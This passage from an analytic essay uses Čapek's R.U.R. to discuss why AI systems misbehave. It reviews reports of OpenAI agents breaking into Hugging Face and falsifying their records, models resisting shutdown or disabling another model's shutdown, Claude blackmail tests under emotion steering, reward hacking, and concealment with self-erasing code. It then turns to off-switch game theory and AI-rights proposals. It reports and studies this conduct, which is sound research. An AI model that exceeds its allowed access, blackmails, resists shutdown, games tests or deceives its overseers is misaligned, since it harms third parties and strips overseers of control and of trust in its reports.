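These agents did not put their own survival first. Handing a task over to a successor fits Bostrom's remark that a particular copy may not matter, but that doesn't explain the sacrifices for agents with different tasks. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may fully explain those sacrifices.

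#### Did they misunderstand their instructions?

The agents' mistake about the scorer explains why they looked for information at Hugging Face, but not why they thought they could take it. Their instructions made clear that they should use only the specified flaw. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task, and some asked whether attacking it was ethical. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that proposed the email dropped the idea. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

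The OpenAI result is worse than the DeepMind one. Gemini resisted shutdown when nobody had told it which instruction took priority, and stopped resisting when somebody did. The OpenAI agents exceeded the limit even though they could state it correctly. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody had explicitly told the agents that staying within the limit mattered more than passing.

People hardly appear in the agents' reasoning, as enemies or otherwise. None of the seven motives in the table is a grievance. The agents worked to get past automated security checks and to fool the imaginary scorer, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people. A search of all the transcripts, about 1,300, found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to what was going on, and none did. Hugging Face had never wronged the agents or threatened to stop them, but it was in the way of what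 they were trying to do.

Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared impossible, and that some chose riskier strategies as they put more effort into reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* treats this persistence as valuable but says it can amplify misalignment. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) adds that some agents cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

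### Failures that serve no goal

All this assumes that the models were pursuing something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how often that is true when a model goes wrong. They divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose one clock is always three minutes fast, and another is three minutes fast half the time and three minutes slow the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first clock's error is all bias, because it is wrong in the same way every time, while the second's is all variance, because its readings average out to the right time. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first clock and 1 for the second. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first clock.

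Researchers asked each model the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and looked at how its answers varied. The questions came from science and general-knowledge exams, programming tasks and a set of questions about AI risk. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

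Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about the same or less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

When researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time. Someone who saw only one answer might have concluded that it dreaded disconnection, or that it didn't mind at all. A single alarming transcript is therefore weak evidence of a settled motive, and studies that repeat a test hundreds of times provide much stronger evidence.

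The Hugging Face attack doesn't look much like an accident of this kind. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. But the agents read each other's messages, so a few persuasive ones could have drawn in the rest, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured separate attempts. The better evidence of a consistent tendency is that many agents with impossible tasks started looking for a way to cheat on their own, before the agents had met.

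Variable behaviour can also conceal a steady goal. A burglar who tries the front door on Monday and a window on Tuesday has changed his method but still wants to get in. Exam questions can't reveal such a goal, because they measure only the answer. The models in the study were also less capable than those of mid-2026, and Hägele and colleagues conclude that their findings make it more important to study models that exploit flaws in how people score them.

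### How far can anyone trust the written reasons?

Much of this evidence consists of what models wrote before they acted. A chain of thought is text the model generates, not a record of the computation that produced the act. The text can influence what the model does next, but training mostly rewards the final result, so the text may omit some causes of the act or mention causes that made no difference. People can misreport their reasons too, as when a man sincerely says he chose a car for its safety record but would have bought it anyway for the colour.

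It is hard to tell from the transcripts why the models chose blackmail, because they gave different reasons for it in nearly the same situation. Several motives may have contributed, or something else may have made blackmail likely and the reasons were only a plausible continuation of the text.

Researchers can check an AI system's stated reason for disobeying by removing that reason and seeing whether the system still disobeys. When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. The resistance disappeared when the DeepMind researchers moved the shutdown to after the task, so the written reason was probably a real cause.

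Nobody has run the obvious experiment on the Hugging Face attack, which would be to run the same agents again after telling them truthfully how OpenAI scored the test, and see whether any of them still took an interest in Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model that had carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use it either. Their account of motive is therefore based on reading records of the attack.

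The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model that took part in the attack, to do most of the reading because many of the transcripts were very long. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators noticed was a small and obvious trial.

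The written reasoning is more credible because the agents made no apparent effort to disguise it, even though they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions and the scorer they imagined could presumably have read both. They probably would not have described their cheating so openly if they had been writing for an audience. Models that knew people were reading their reasoning might be less frank.

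### Staged tests

Gemini may have taken the shutdown message to be part of the puzzle. It raised this possibility in a third of the runs in which it failed to comply at once. After the researchers told it to expect such a message, failures were much rarer, but it raised the possibility in 89% of them. If a model thinks the real challenge is to get past the shutdown, its attempts to do so show an eagerness to solve puzzles and tell us little about what it would do if it believed the threat.

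Test designers can also push a model towards disobedience. Fortune (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the prompts did not stress the importance of achieving a goal. The team added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. This again suggests that the models were protecting the goal more than themselves.

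The same report describes an experiment in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect *other* models from shutdown. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had a history of friendly dealings with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts contained nothing about how important the task was. Gemini was in no danger itself, and saving the other model would not obviously have helped Gemini finish its own work. Like the OpenAI agents' sacrifices, this looks more like loyalty than self-preservation or a calculation about the task. Models could have learned loyal behaviour from training to cooperate or from human writing.

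A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse as a result. Palisade Research warns that a model may act well because it shares its makers' values or because it knows it is being evaluated, and that motives become harder to infer from behaviour as models get better at recognising evaluations. Actions taken during a test can also have real consequences. The OpenAI agents knew they were being tested, and many of them also wrote that Hugging Face was not part of the test.

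## Can a language model act out a resentment learned from human writing?

In the last act of *R.U.R.*, Damon explains the massacre by telling Alquist to read the history books. Language models are trained on history books too, along with many complaints from badly treated workers and stories about robots that rebel. A model might therefore turn on people because the character it is playing would do so. Damon's answer comes close to describing this third kind of revolt, but neither resentment nor instrumental convergence explains it. The model wouldn't have to resent anybody, and it might have no goal that more power would serve.

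### From predicting text to sending an email

A letter might begin, "I gave this firm thirty years, and on Friday a guard walked me to the door." To predict the rest, a model has to infer that the writer is angry, whom he blames, and what people in his position tend to write next. He is more likely to threaten to call a lawyer than to change the subject. Models practice this kind of prediction during pre-training, on text by people in many moods.

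Post-training then teaches the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant with a name such as Claude. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes this more as selecting one or more of the many personas a model inherits from human writing than as giving it a new goal. If the assistant is then in a scene where such a character usually rebels, the model becomes more likely to write that the assistant rebels.

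Whether a model's written threat has real effects depends on what the developers have connected the model to. A threat in a story stays in the story, but if the model controls an email account, software carries out the commands in its text and a supervisor receives the threat. An actor playing Othello can distinguish the play from real life, so he doesn't strangle his colleague. A model may be unable to tell whether its email will reach a real supervisor or a fictional one.

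If a language model revolted by acting out a resentment learned from human writing, the revolt should depend more on how that writing portrays such revolts than on whether the model had been mistreated or stood to gain anything. Giving the model a different idea of its character could end the revolt, even if its goal and treatment stayed the same.

Amodei reports a similar case, in which Anthropic's researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and became destructive in other ways too. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. Claude could still cheat, but doing so no longer implied that it had a bad character. "Decided" is Amodei's interpretation, but it is hard to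 see why permission to cheat would have made a model less destructive if it was simply seeking power or high scores.

In another experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees because it believed it should work against evil people. This is closer to moral indignation than to power-seeking, although Amodei doesn't mention any wrong done to Claude itself.

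### What happens when researchers turn up the anger

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions inside a model in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about a thousand stories for each of 171 emotions, then used the stories to find the pattern of activity in Claude's network that went with each emotion. They call these patterns emotion vectors. They could watch a vector rise and fall while the model worked, or strengthen and weaken it artificially, which they call steering.

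They tried this on the blackmail test, in which an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the model down. The percentages below come from *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), and the other results come from The Decoder's article *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*.

| What the researchers changed | What the model did |
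|---|---|
| Nothing | Blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs |
| More desperation, less calm | Blackmailed him in 72% of runs |
| Less desperation, more calm | Never blackmailed him |
| Less calm | Wrote outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." |
| Somewhat more anger | Blackmailed him more often |
| Much more anger | Told the whole company about the affair |

The last row is the closest any of these experiments comes to a resentful machine. The very angry model told everyone, which punished the executive and gave up the model's only leverage.

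But the researchers had introduced the anger themselves. When they didn't intervene, the desperation vector rose as the model weighed its options and chose blackmail, then fell when it returned to routine emails. A person who feels cornered may act this way without thinking that anyone has wronged them. The experiment shows that a model can act like an aggrieved employee, but gives little reason to think that grievance caused the blackmail in the original test.

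In another case, a user asked for help getting young people on low incomes to spend more, and the anger vector rose without steering as the model worked through the harm this would do. Strawson distinguished such indignation on behalf of others from resentment of a wrong to oneself. The fear vector likewise rose when a user mentioned increasing doses of Tylenol, up to 16,000 milligrams, although the pills posed no danger to the model.

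Desperation also affected how often the model cheated. The researchers gave it programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The desperation vector became more active with each failure, until the model found a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Strengthening the vector made the model cheat more, sometimes with no emotional language in its reasoning. This is another reason for caution about a model's written reasoning, which can read as calm while the model is in a state that would agitate a person.

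The blackmail experiment used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves this way. A smaller study, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, found a similar effect in Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model blackmailed an executive in about two-thirds of runs, and shifting it toward "desperate" or "calm" raised or lowered that rate. Adjusting the more obvious internal signal, which indicated the choice the model was about to make, was much less effective at controlling the blackmail.

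### Feeling, function and imitation

A man who shouts at a bank clerk may feel furious. He may be in a state that works like anger but not notice it, like someone who snaps at people all morning and is surprised to be told he is in a bad mood. Or he may be imitating anger because the bank hired him to test its staff.

The steering experiments rule out the shallowest kind of imitation, in which only the model's wording becomes angry or desperate. Strengthening a vector changed what the model did, sometimes without changing its wording.

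It is harder to rule out a deeper kind of imitation, in which the model works out what a desperate person would do and then does it. The same desperation vector becomes active whether the model is dealing with its own situation, a user's or a fictional character's. If the model did this in every situation where desperation would matter, it isn't clear how imitating desperation would differ from being in a state that works like it.

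The study has no bearing on whether Claude feels anything. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" and says the vectors are not evidence of subjective experience.

Goldenberg and Gross think even "functional emotions" is too strong a term for what Anthropic found in Claude. For them, an emotion must involve interpreting situations flexibly and must reorganise how the whole system works, as fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions. They don't require a body, a face or conscious feeling, and they accept that a crowd can have an emotion. They think Claude partly meets the requirement of flexible interpretation, but that Anthropic has found concepts of emotions rather than emotions.

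One of their arguments is that brain scans of frightened people don't show a single consistent pattern, so a consistent fear vector looks more like the meaning of a word than like fear. This argument seems weak because they also hold that an emotion can take any physical form, in which case a machine's fear needn't vary just because a brain's does.

The argument about reorganisation is better, particularly for resentment. Human anger lasts a while and affects what the person does next, but the vectors in Claude follow whatever is happening at the moment. A cheated bookkeeper who forgot his anger each time he turned to the next invoice probably wouldn't tamper with the firm's accounts. A language model with nothing more lasting than these vectors would be bad at holding a grudge, but even a brief state could be long enough for it to send a threatening email.

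#### An emotion or a situation?

The vectors may instead track situations. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that a model recognises circumstances such as "running out of options under pressure" and does what usually follows in human writing. People describe such circumstances in emotional language, so researchers looking for desperation would find a signal whether the vectors track the emotion or the situation.

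The best evidence that distress is not the general cause of misbehaviour comes from a later and more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that strengthening positive emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, while strengthening negative ones made it less likely. Paranoia, an emotional state, had much the same effect as perfectionism, a character trait, because both made the model stop and think. Peiris argues that positive language tends to accompany situations in which an agent has a clear path and acts decisively, whatever the agent is doing.

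Some of the other evidence in the paper is less convincing. Peiris argues that a model steered towards desperation should have looked desperate if desperation was driving it, but people can act out of desperation without showing it. Peiris also finds it odd that vectors for hope and satisfaction rose while Mythos Preview presented a wrong proof. This is less odd given that students often feel hopeful and satisfied about proofs that are wrong.

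The two hypotheses make different predictions about episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing, in one case with code that erased itself. Anthropic's published analysis found signals for concealment and for avoiding suspicion, but did not report the emotion vectors. If those vectors showed no change during the episodes, that would mean a model could deceive people without anything resembling anger or fear. Under either hypothesis, the model learned largely from human writing.

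### Did stories about evil machines cause the blackmail?

In May 2026, Anthropic blamed human writing for the blackmail in its tests. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company's researchers pointed to science fiction in a more technical post.

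The Next Web (2026) lists more possible sources, from online discussions of Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, to earnest essays about misalignment. The argument that a machine would resist shutdown in order to fetch the coffee is also on the internet, so a model could act out Russell's robot as easily as Radius. Even a model that wrote out a perfect instrumental argument before disabling its off switch might be imitating text it was trained on.

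Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the company's success in removing the behaviour doesn't prove it. Anthropic says that its later models, which it trained differently, never blackmail anyone in these tests, but training can remove a behaviour without revealing where it came from. Blaming the internet is also fairly convenient for Anthropic because it draws attention away from the company's own choice of training data.

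In a controlled test reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying the material about AI in the training data. One version used ordinary web text. Another used the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, including negative portrayals of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two used ordinary text plus millions of invented news stories, research papers, science fiction passages, film plots and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other.

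The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 situations. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The invented documents covered most of the situations, which came from articles and similar sources, but not the rest, which came from textbooks. The table shows the share of bad choices before any post-training.

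| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI in a model's training data clearly affects its answers. Removing most of that text cut the bad choices by about a third on one set of questions and nearly half on the other. Adding stories of AI behaving badly had surprisingly little effect, and that effect didn't extend to the textbook questions. With those stories added, the model chose the bad option 51% of the time, but guessing between two options would give 50%, so the result is hardly evidence of a consistent preference for bad behaviour. Adding accounts of AI behaving well had by far the largest effect.

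Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training. Given a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about good behaviour. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. However, in some versions trained on the bad examples only towards the end of initial training, the damage persisted after post-training.

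This partly supports Anthropic, but it doesn't show that fiction was to blame, because the filter also removed factual writing about AI. The models were also far smaller than Claude, and they chose between two written answers, with no tools to act with. Tice and colleagues designed the bad options, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, to be useful for many different goals. The models had picked up some of the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot from their training text, but the experiment didn't test resentment, so it doesn't show whether they had also picked up Radius's contempt.

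### Does tedious work produce a grievance?

Andy Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen came closer to testing resentment in an experiment from February 2026, which they describe in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* They told each AI agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document. Over 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, they varied four things:

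- The work: the manager either accepted the summary quickly or rejected adequate summaries five or six times without explaining what was wrong.
- The pay: everyone earned the same, or some earned more because of their performance, a coin toss or favouritism towards a system run by humans.
- The manager's manner: respectful or curt.
- The stakes: some agents heard that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced".

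Afterwards the agents filled in a political questionnaire, rating each statement from 1 to 7. Those that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system. The biggest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet's answers also became more favourable to trade unions and redistribution, but the other two models' answers didn't. When the agents wrote tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that most distinguished the overworked ones.

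The changes were small, though, at about 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most a third of a point. Marginal Revolution's post on the experiment was titled *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026), and the answer is probably "slightly". Sonnet's shift was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is conventionally a medium to large effect, but a shift of a few tenths of a point can equal that many standard deviations only if the answers vary little from one session to the next.

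Rudeness and unfair pay are standard causes of resentment, but neither changed the agents' attitudes much, even though a coin toss decided who was paid less. The agents responded mainly to the repetitive work. This matters for the resentment explanation because, on Strawson's account, a resentful worker should care a good deal about whether the manager treats him with contempt. However, the test doesn't cleanly separate repetition from injustice, because the manager's refusal to explain the rejections was itself unfair. A version in which the manager apologised and gave a good reason for each revision would show whether the agents minded the repetition or the injustice.

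Hall, Imas and Nguyen accept that the agents may have been playing a role, taking on the outlook of the kind of people who do such work. The experiment gave them plenty of cues for this role by calling them workers, putting them under a manager and then asking what they thought of unions. Some of the agents' writing also showed that they knew they were in a study.

A role can still last longer than one conversation. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes to future instances of themselves, and new agents read these notes before doing the easy version of the job. On average, those that received notes from overworked agents also had less faith in the system, although they weren't overworked themselves. So a model could carry a resentment between conversations through written notes, even if its emotion vectors fade within moments. The notes rarely mentioned politics, and one by Gemini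 complained about being unheard but hardly called for revolt, advising its successor to guard against that frustration and "simply execute the task as given".

The agents complained in writing, but Hall, Imas and Nguyen did not test whether the agents would also work more slowly or sabotage anything. The researchers plan to study that next.

Much weaker evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where agents posted complaints about people in early 2026. An agent's owner can tell it to complain or give it a rebellious character to play, and a person can write a post and pass it off as an agent's. Without a reliable count of the posts that people prompted or wrote, nobody can tell from the forum how often agents complain unprompted. Even the genuine posts would come from models trained on a great deal of human grumbling on forums.

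### Is power-seeking a persona too?

Amodei uses personas to argue against the general argument for power-seeking. In that argument, as he describes it, a model trained on many kinds of task learns that gaining power helps with most of them, then applies that lesson in the real world at people's expense. He thinks this conceptual argument is too vague, and has too many hidden assumptions, to be treated as a proof. One assumption is that a model pursues a single narrow goal "monomaniacally". Anthropic's research, he writes, shows that models are far more psychologically complicated. Post-training can also teach a model *how* to do a job, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the intended result.

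He still expects some of the strange behaviour that comes out of training to be persistent and destructive, and he gives several ways this might happen. Stories in the training data about AI rebellion could shape what models expect of themselves and lead them to rebel. A model could decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or that it is in a video game which it wins by killing all the other players. It might even seek power as a final goal because it has a power-hungry personality, like a person who simply enjoys being an evil mastermind.

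Of these examples, exterminating humanity over its treatment of animals is the closest to the robot revolt in Čapek's play. It would be punishment for a wrong, although one done to animals rather than to the AI.

Defenders of the power-seeking argument think Amodei has attacked a caricature. Yudkowsky objected to the word "monomaniacally". The argument doesn't depend on a machine having only one goal, since a machine that wanted a hundred different things would find money and electricity useful for most of them. One segment of Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, a discussion with Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is titled "The 'Inevitability' Strawman". Carlsmith would fit such a complaint, because he takes the argument seriously without thinking that catastrophe is inevitable. But Yudkowsky and Soares do hold something close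 to the view that it is.

The more serious reply is that power is useful because of how the world works, whatever the machine's psychology. Generals, companies and computer viruses all do better with more resources. A system that could carry out very difficult projects would have to be good at finding plans that work, and many of those plans involve gaining power. On this view, the complicated character of present models is mostly evidence that they are still too weak for the argument to apply.

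Someone can see that a plan would work and not want to carry it out. A programmer may realise that she could finish early by stealing a colleague's password, without being tempted to do it. If training mostly gives models the habits of good programmers, more capable models might be like her. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood their rules and broke them anyway. That attack came six months after Amodei's essay and is better evidence for his opponents than anything they had in January.

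Personas and instrumental reasoning can also combine, with a persona supplying the goal and a capable model working out what would help achieve it. A model that had slipped into the role of Radius could work out that capturing the power station first would help, without feeling his contempt.

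## What would prevent each kind of revolt?

Young Rossum's first robots had neither feelings nor ambitions, so they could hardly have rebelled out of resentment or to gain power. The obvious ways to prevent a revolt from resentment are to leave out feelings, treat the machines well or set them free. To prevent power-seeking that arises from a machine's goals, people have to change the goals, make the machine less sure of them, or take away its opportunity to act.

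Rossum's remedy of leaving out feelings is hard to copy because nobody assembles a language model's character from parts, and training on human writing gives it states that work somewhat like anger and desperation. Better training text may help with those states, but a machine without feelings could still have a goal that people obstruct. Leaving out wants as well would deal with both kinds of revolt, but customers want agents that keep working until the job is done, and a robot with no wants will still massacre people if its commander tells it to.

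Freeing robots would remove one cause of resentment, though in *R.U.R.* Radius turns down Helena's offer of equality. Freeing a machine with a harmful goal would mostly give it more opportunity to pursue that goal.

### Two schemes from *R.U.R.*

Domin plans to make national robots to reduce the opportunity for revolt. The union in Le Havre had called on all the robots of the world, and Domin wants the next generation to be unable to understand such a call. In Wyllie's translation of Čapek, Domin says mankind needs another hundred years to become what it could be, whatever it takes.

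Dividing the robots makes some sense, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through messages. But separate languages are a weak barrier to robots with perfect memories, and Sulla already speaks four. Developers can keep agents apart without teaching them to hate each other, and the hatred would make the robots more dangerous to people. It would give each robot a new final goal of harming robots from other factories, and the robot would want weapons, mines and land that people are using.

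Busman plans to give the robots a reason to let people live. He would tell them that without Rossum's manuscript they will die out within twenty years, then offer them the manuscript, the factory and the island if they let the people sail away. He calls this "something for something". When his colleagues vote to sell, Busman laughs at them for thinking he meant to hand over the *whole* manuscript. Domin insists on honesty. He worries that whoever holds the secret will be master of the world, but he eventually agrees to sell.

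He has guessed correctly what the robots will want. A year later they tell Alquist to name any price for it. But neither side could trust the other to keep the bargain. Once the robots had the manuscript and could make more robots, they would need nothing else from people, and they could use their gunboat to sink the people's ship. If the people sailed before handing it over, they could cheat, as Busman wanted to.

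The plan collapses when Domin finds that Helena has burned the manuscript. Busman runs out to offer the robots half a billion in cash and cheques instead, which is a poor incentive because they have never wanted to buy anything. He dies when he touches the garden fence, which his colleagues have electrified.

### A robot that lets people switch it off

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues look for a goal that would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot's goal is to do whatever is good for a particular person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait, giving her a chance to switch it off.

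Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old letters. Throwing them out is worth +1 if the owner would be glad to be rid of them and −1 if she would be sorry. The robot estimates a 60% chance that she would be glad.

- Throwing the letters out at once is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, if she knows what she wants, because she will stop the robot only when it is about to make a mistake.

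So the robot waits because her decision gives it information about the letters, not because it values being switched off. The earlier off-switch calculation treated interference only as a risk to the task, with a probability of 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that kind of interruption to being struck by lightning, which gives the robot no information about whether it was doing the right thing. A robot that sees human interference this way never does better by waiting.

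People make mistakes, of course. If the owner makes the wrong choice one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is still better than 0.2. But if the robot is certain that she would be glad, acting at once is worth 1 and waiting only 0.9, so it throws the letters out. More generally, if the robot thinks its plan is good with probability *p* (at least one half) and the owner errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth *p* − *e* and acting is worth 2*p* − 1. It should wait only if

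*e* < 1 − *p*.

The robot should defer to its owner only while she is less likely to be wrong than it is. So a robot that is 95% sure it is right will ignore an owner who is wrong 10% of the time.

People would sometimes want a machine to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The danger is that a very confident machine may trust every adult's judgment as little as a toddler's.

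Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner likes wouldn't know which plans to suggest. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A company competing for customers might therefore be tempted to make its machines too confident.

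#### Where the argument breaks down

The original paper assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the person errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. This makes the result more general but doesn't answer the more serious objections.

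One limitation is that the robot may be able to learn without waiting for its owner. Suppose it could disable its switch, read the letters, find out for certain whether the owner would miss them, and then decide. This plan is worth 0.6, while waiting for an owner who errs one time in ten is worth 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that a robot that has learned everything it can from people has no reason to keep listening to them, even if it is still unsure.

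*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) also considers cases where the robot knows things the person doesn't. If the robot has seen that the letters are photocopies and the originals are safe in a drawer, it may expect the owner to stop it for a sensible but mistaken reason. If it can't tell her what it has seen, it does better by going ahead. This will happen more often as machines come to know more than the people supervising them.

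Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that errors in the robot's programming can remove its incentive to obey. For example, the programmers might have left sentimental value off the list of things an owner could care about. The robot then couldn't learn from her protests that the letters matter to her, and might conclude that she was confused.

The most important objection for present AI systems is that the robot must *already* want what is good for the person, and nobody knows how to write that goal into a language model. Uncertainty alone does not make a robot safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very unsure how OpenAI would score them, and they broke in to find out. A resentful robot could be no safer, since it might learn exactly what its owner wanted and do the opposite.

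### Making peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that an AI's goals are at least partly wrong. They propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies already can. They argue that humans should grant these rights out of self-interest, whether or not an AI can suffer or has a grievance.

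They describe the present situation as a game in which an AI company and the AI it owns can each attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack. The company will want to do this if the AI's goals are wrong, and the AI can foresee that.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0; people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

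The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

The kindest-looking reform is to give the AI a right not to be shut down or reprogrammed, while still making it work for people. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI would then get 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a war, so it prefers to obey, and people prefer using its labour to leaving it alone, so the two sides stay at peace.

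In this model, people would put themselves in danger if they stopped exploiting the AI but changed nothing else, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by leaving them alone.

The peace is also fragile. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to divide, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. The AI also has little reason to trust the promise, since people would gain by breaking it. They would be especially tempted if they expected the AI to grow stronger, because they might not get another chance to defeat it.

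Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they do, but either can get 5 by cheating the other, who gets 0. Without a court, neither should risk trading. If a court makes cheaters pay, so that breaking the deal leaves each side with 2, both do best by keeping it. Under such a contract, an AI might supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals.

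Salib and Goldstein admit that one big contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue. Busman's bargain has a similar weakness. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on billions of small deals, each of which a court could enforce. An AI that attacked would give up all future deals. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it.

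This proposal might also reduce resentment, although the argument for it doesn't depend on that. A machine that believed somebody had wronged it could take them to court, and it would no longer work only for people who give it orders. The proposal would do little to satisfy a robot like Radius, who wanted to be master of people rather than their business partner.

#### Would the machines keep trading?

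Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that are strong enough to threaten people but weak enough that a war would be risky for them. They think these AIs could include machines that are better than people at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because he frees her to spend more time on surgery. Similarly, an AI might pay people to do work that isn't worth its own time.

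Trade can be better than no trade, but an AI could also take what it wants. The rebels in *The War with the Newts* offered to buy the continents while they were already sinking them. People occupy land and use electricity, and a machine that could easily seize both would keep the peace only if trading with people was worth more.

An AI might also use its earnings to become powerful enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade would usually outweigh this risk, but they don't claim to have removed it. They treat all people as one player and all AIs as another, but in practice one reckless company or one hostile AI could start a conflict that the others had good reason to avoid.

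The proposal offers little to an agent that cares only about its present task. An agent that wants to pass a test by Friday would have no use for future income unless it could spend the money on passing. Rights would matter more to machines with lasting goals of their own, but those are the machines people have most reason not to build.

### Promises to retired models

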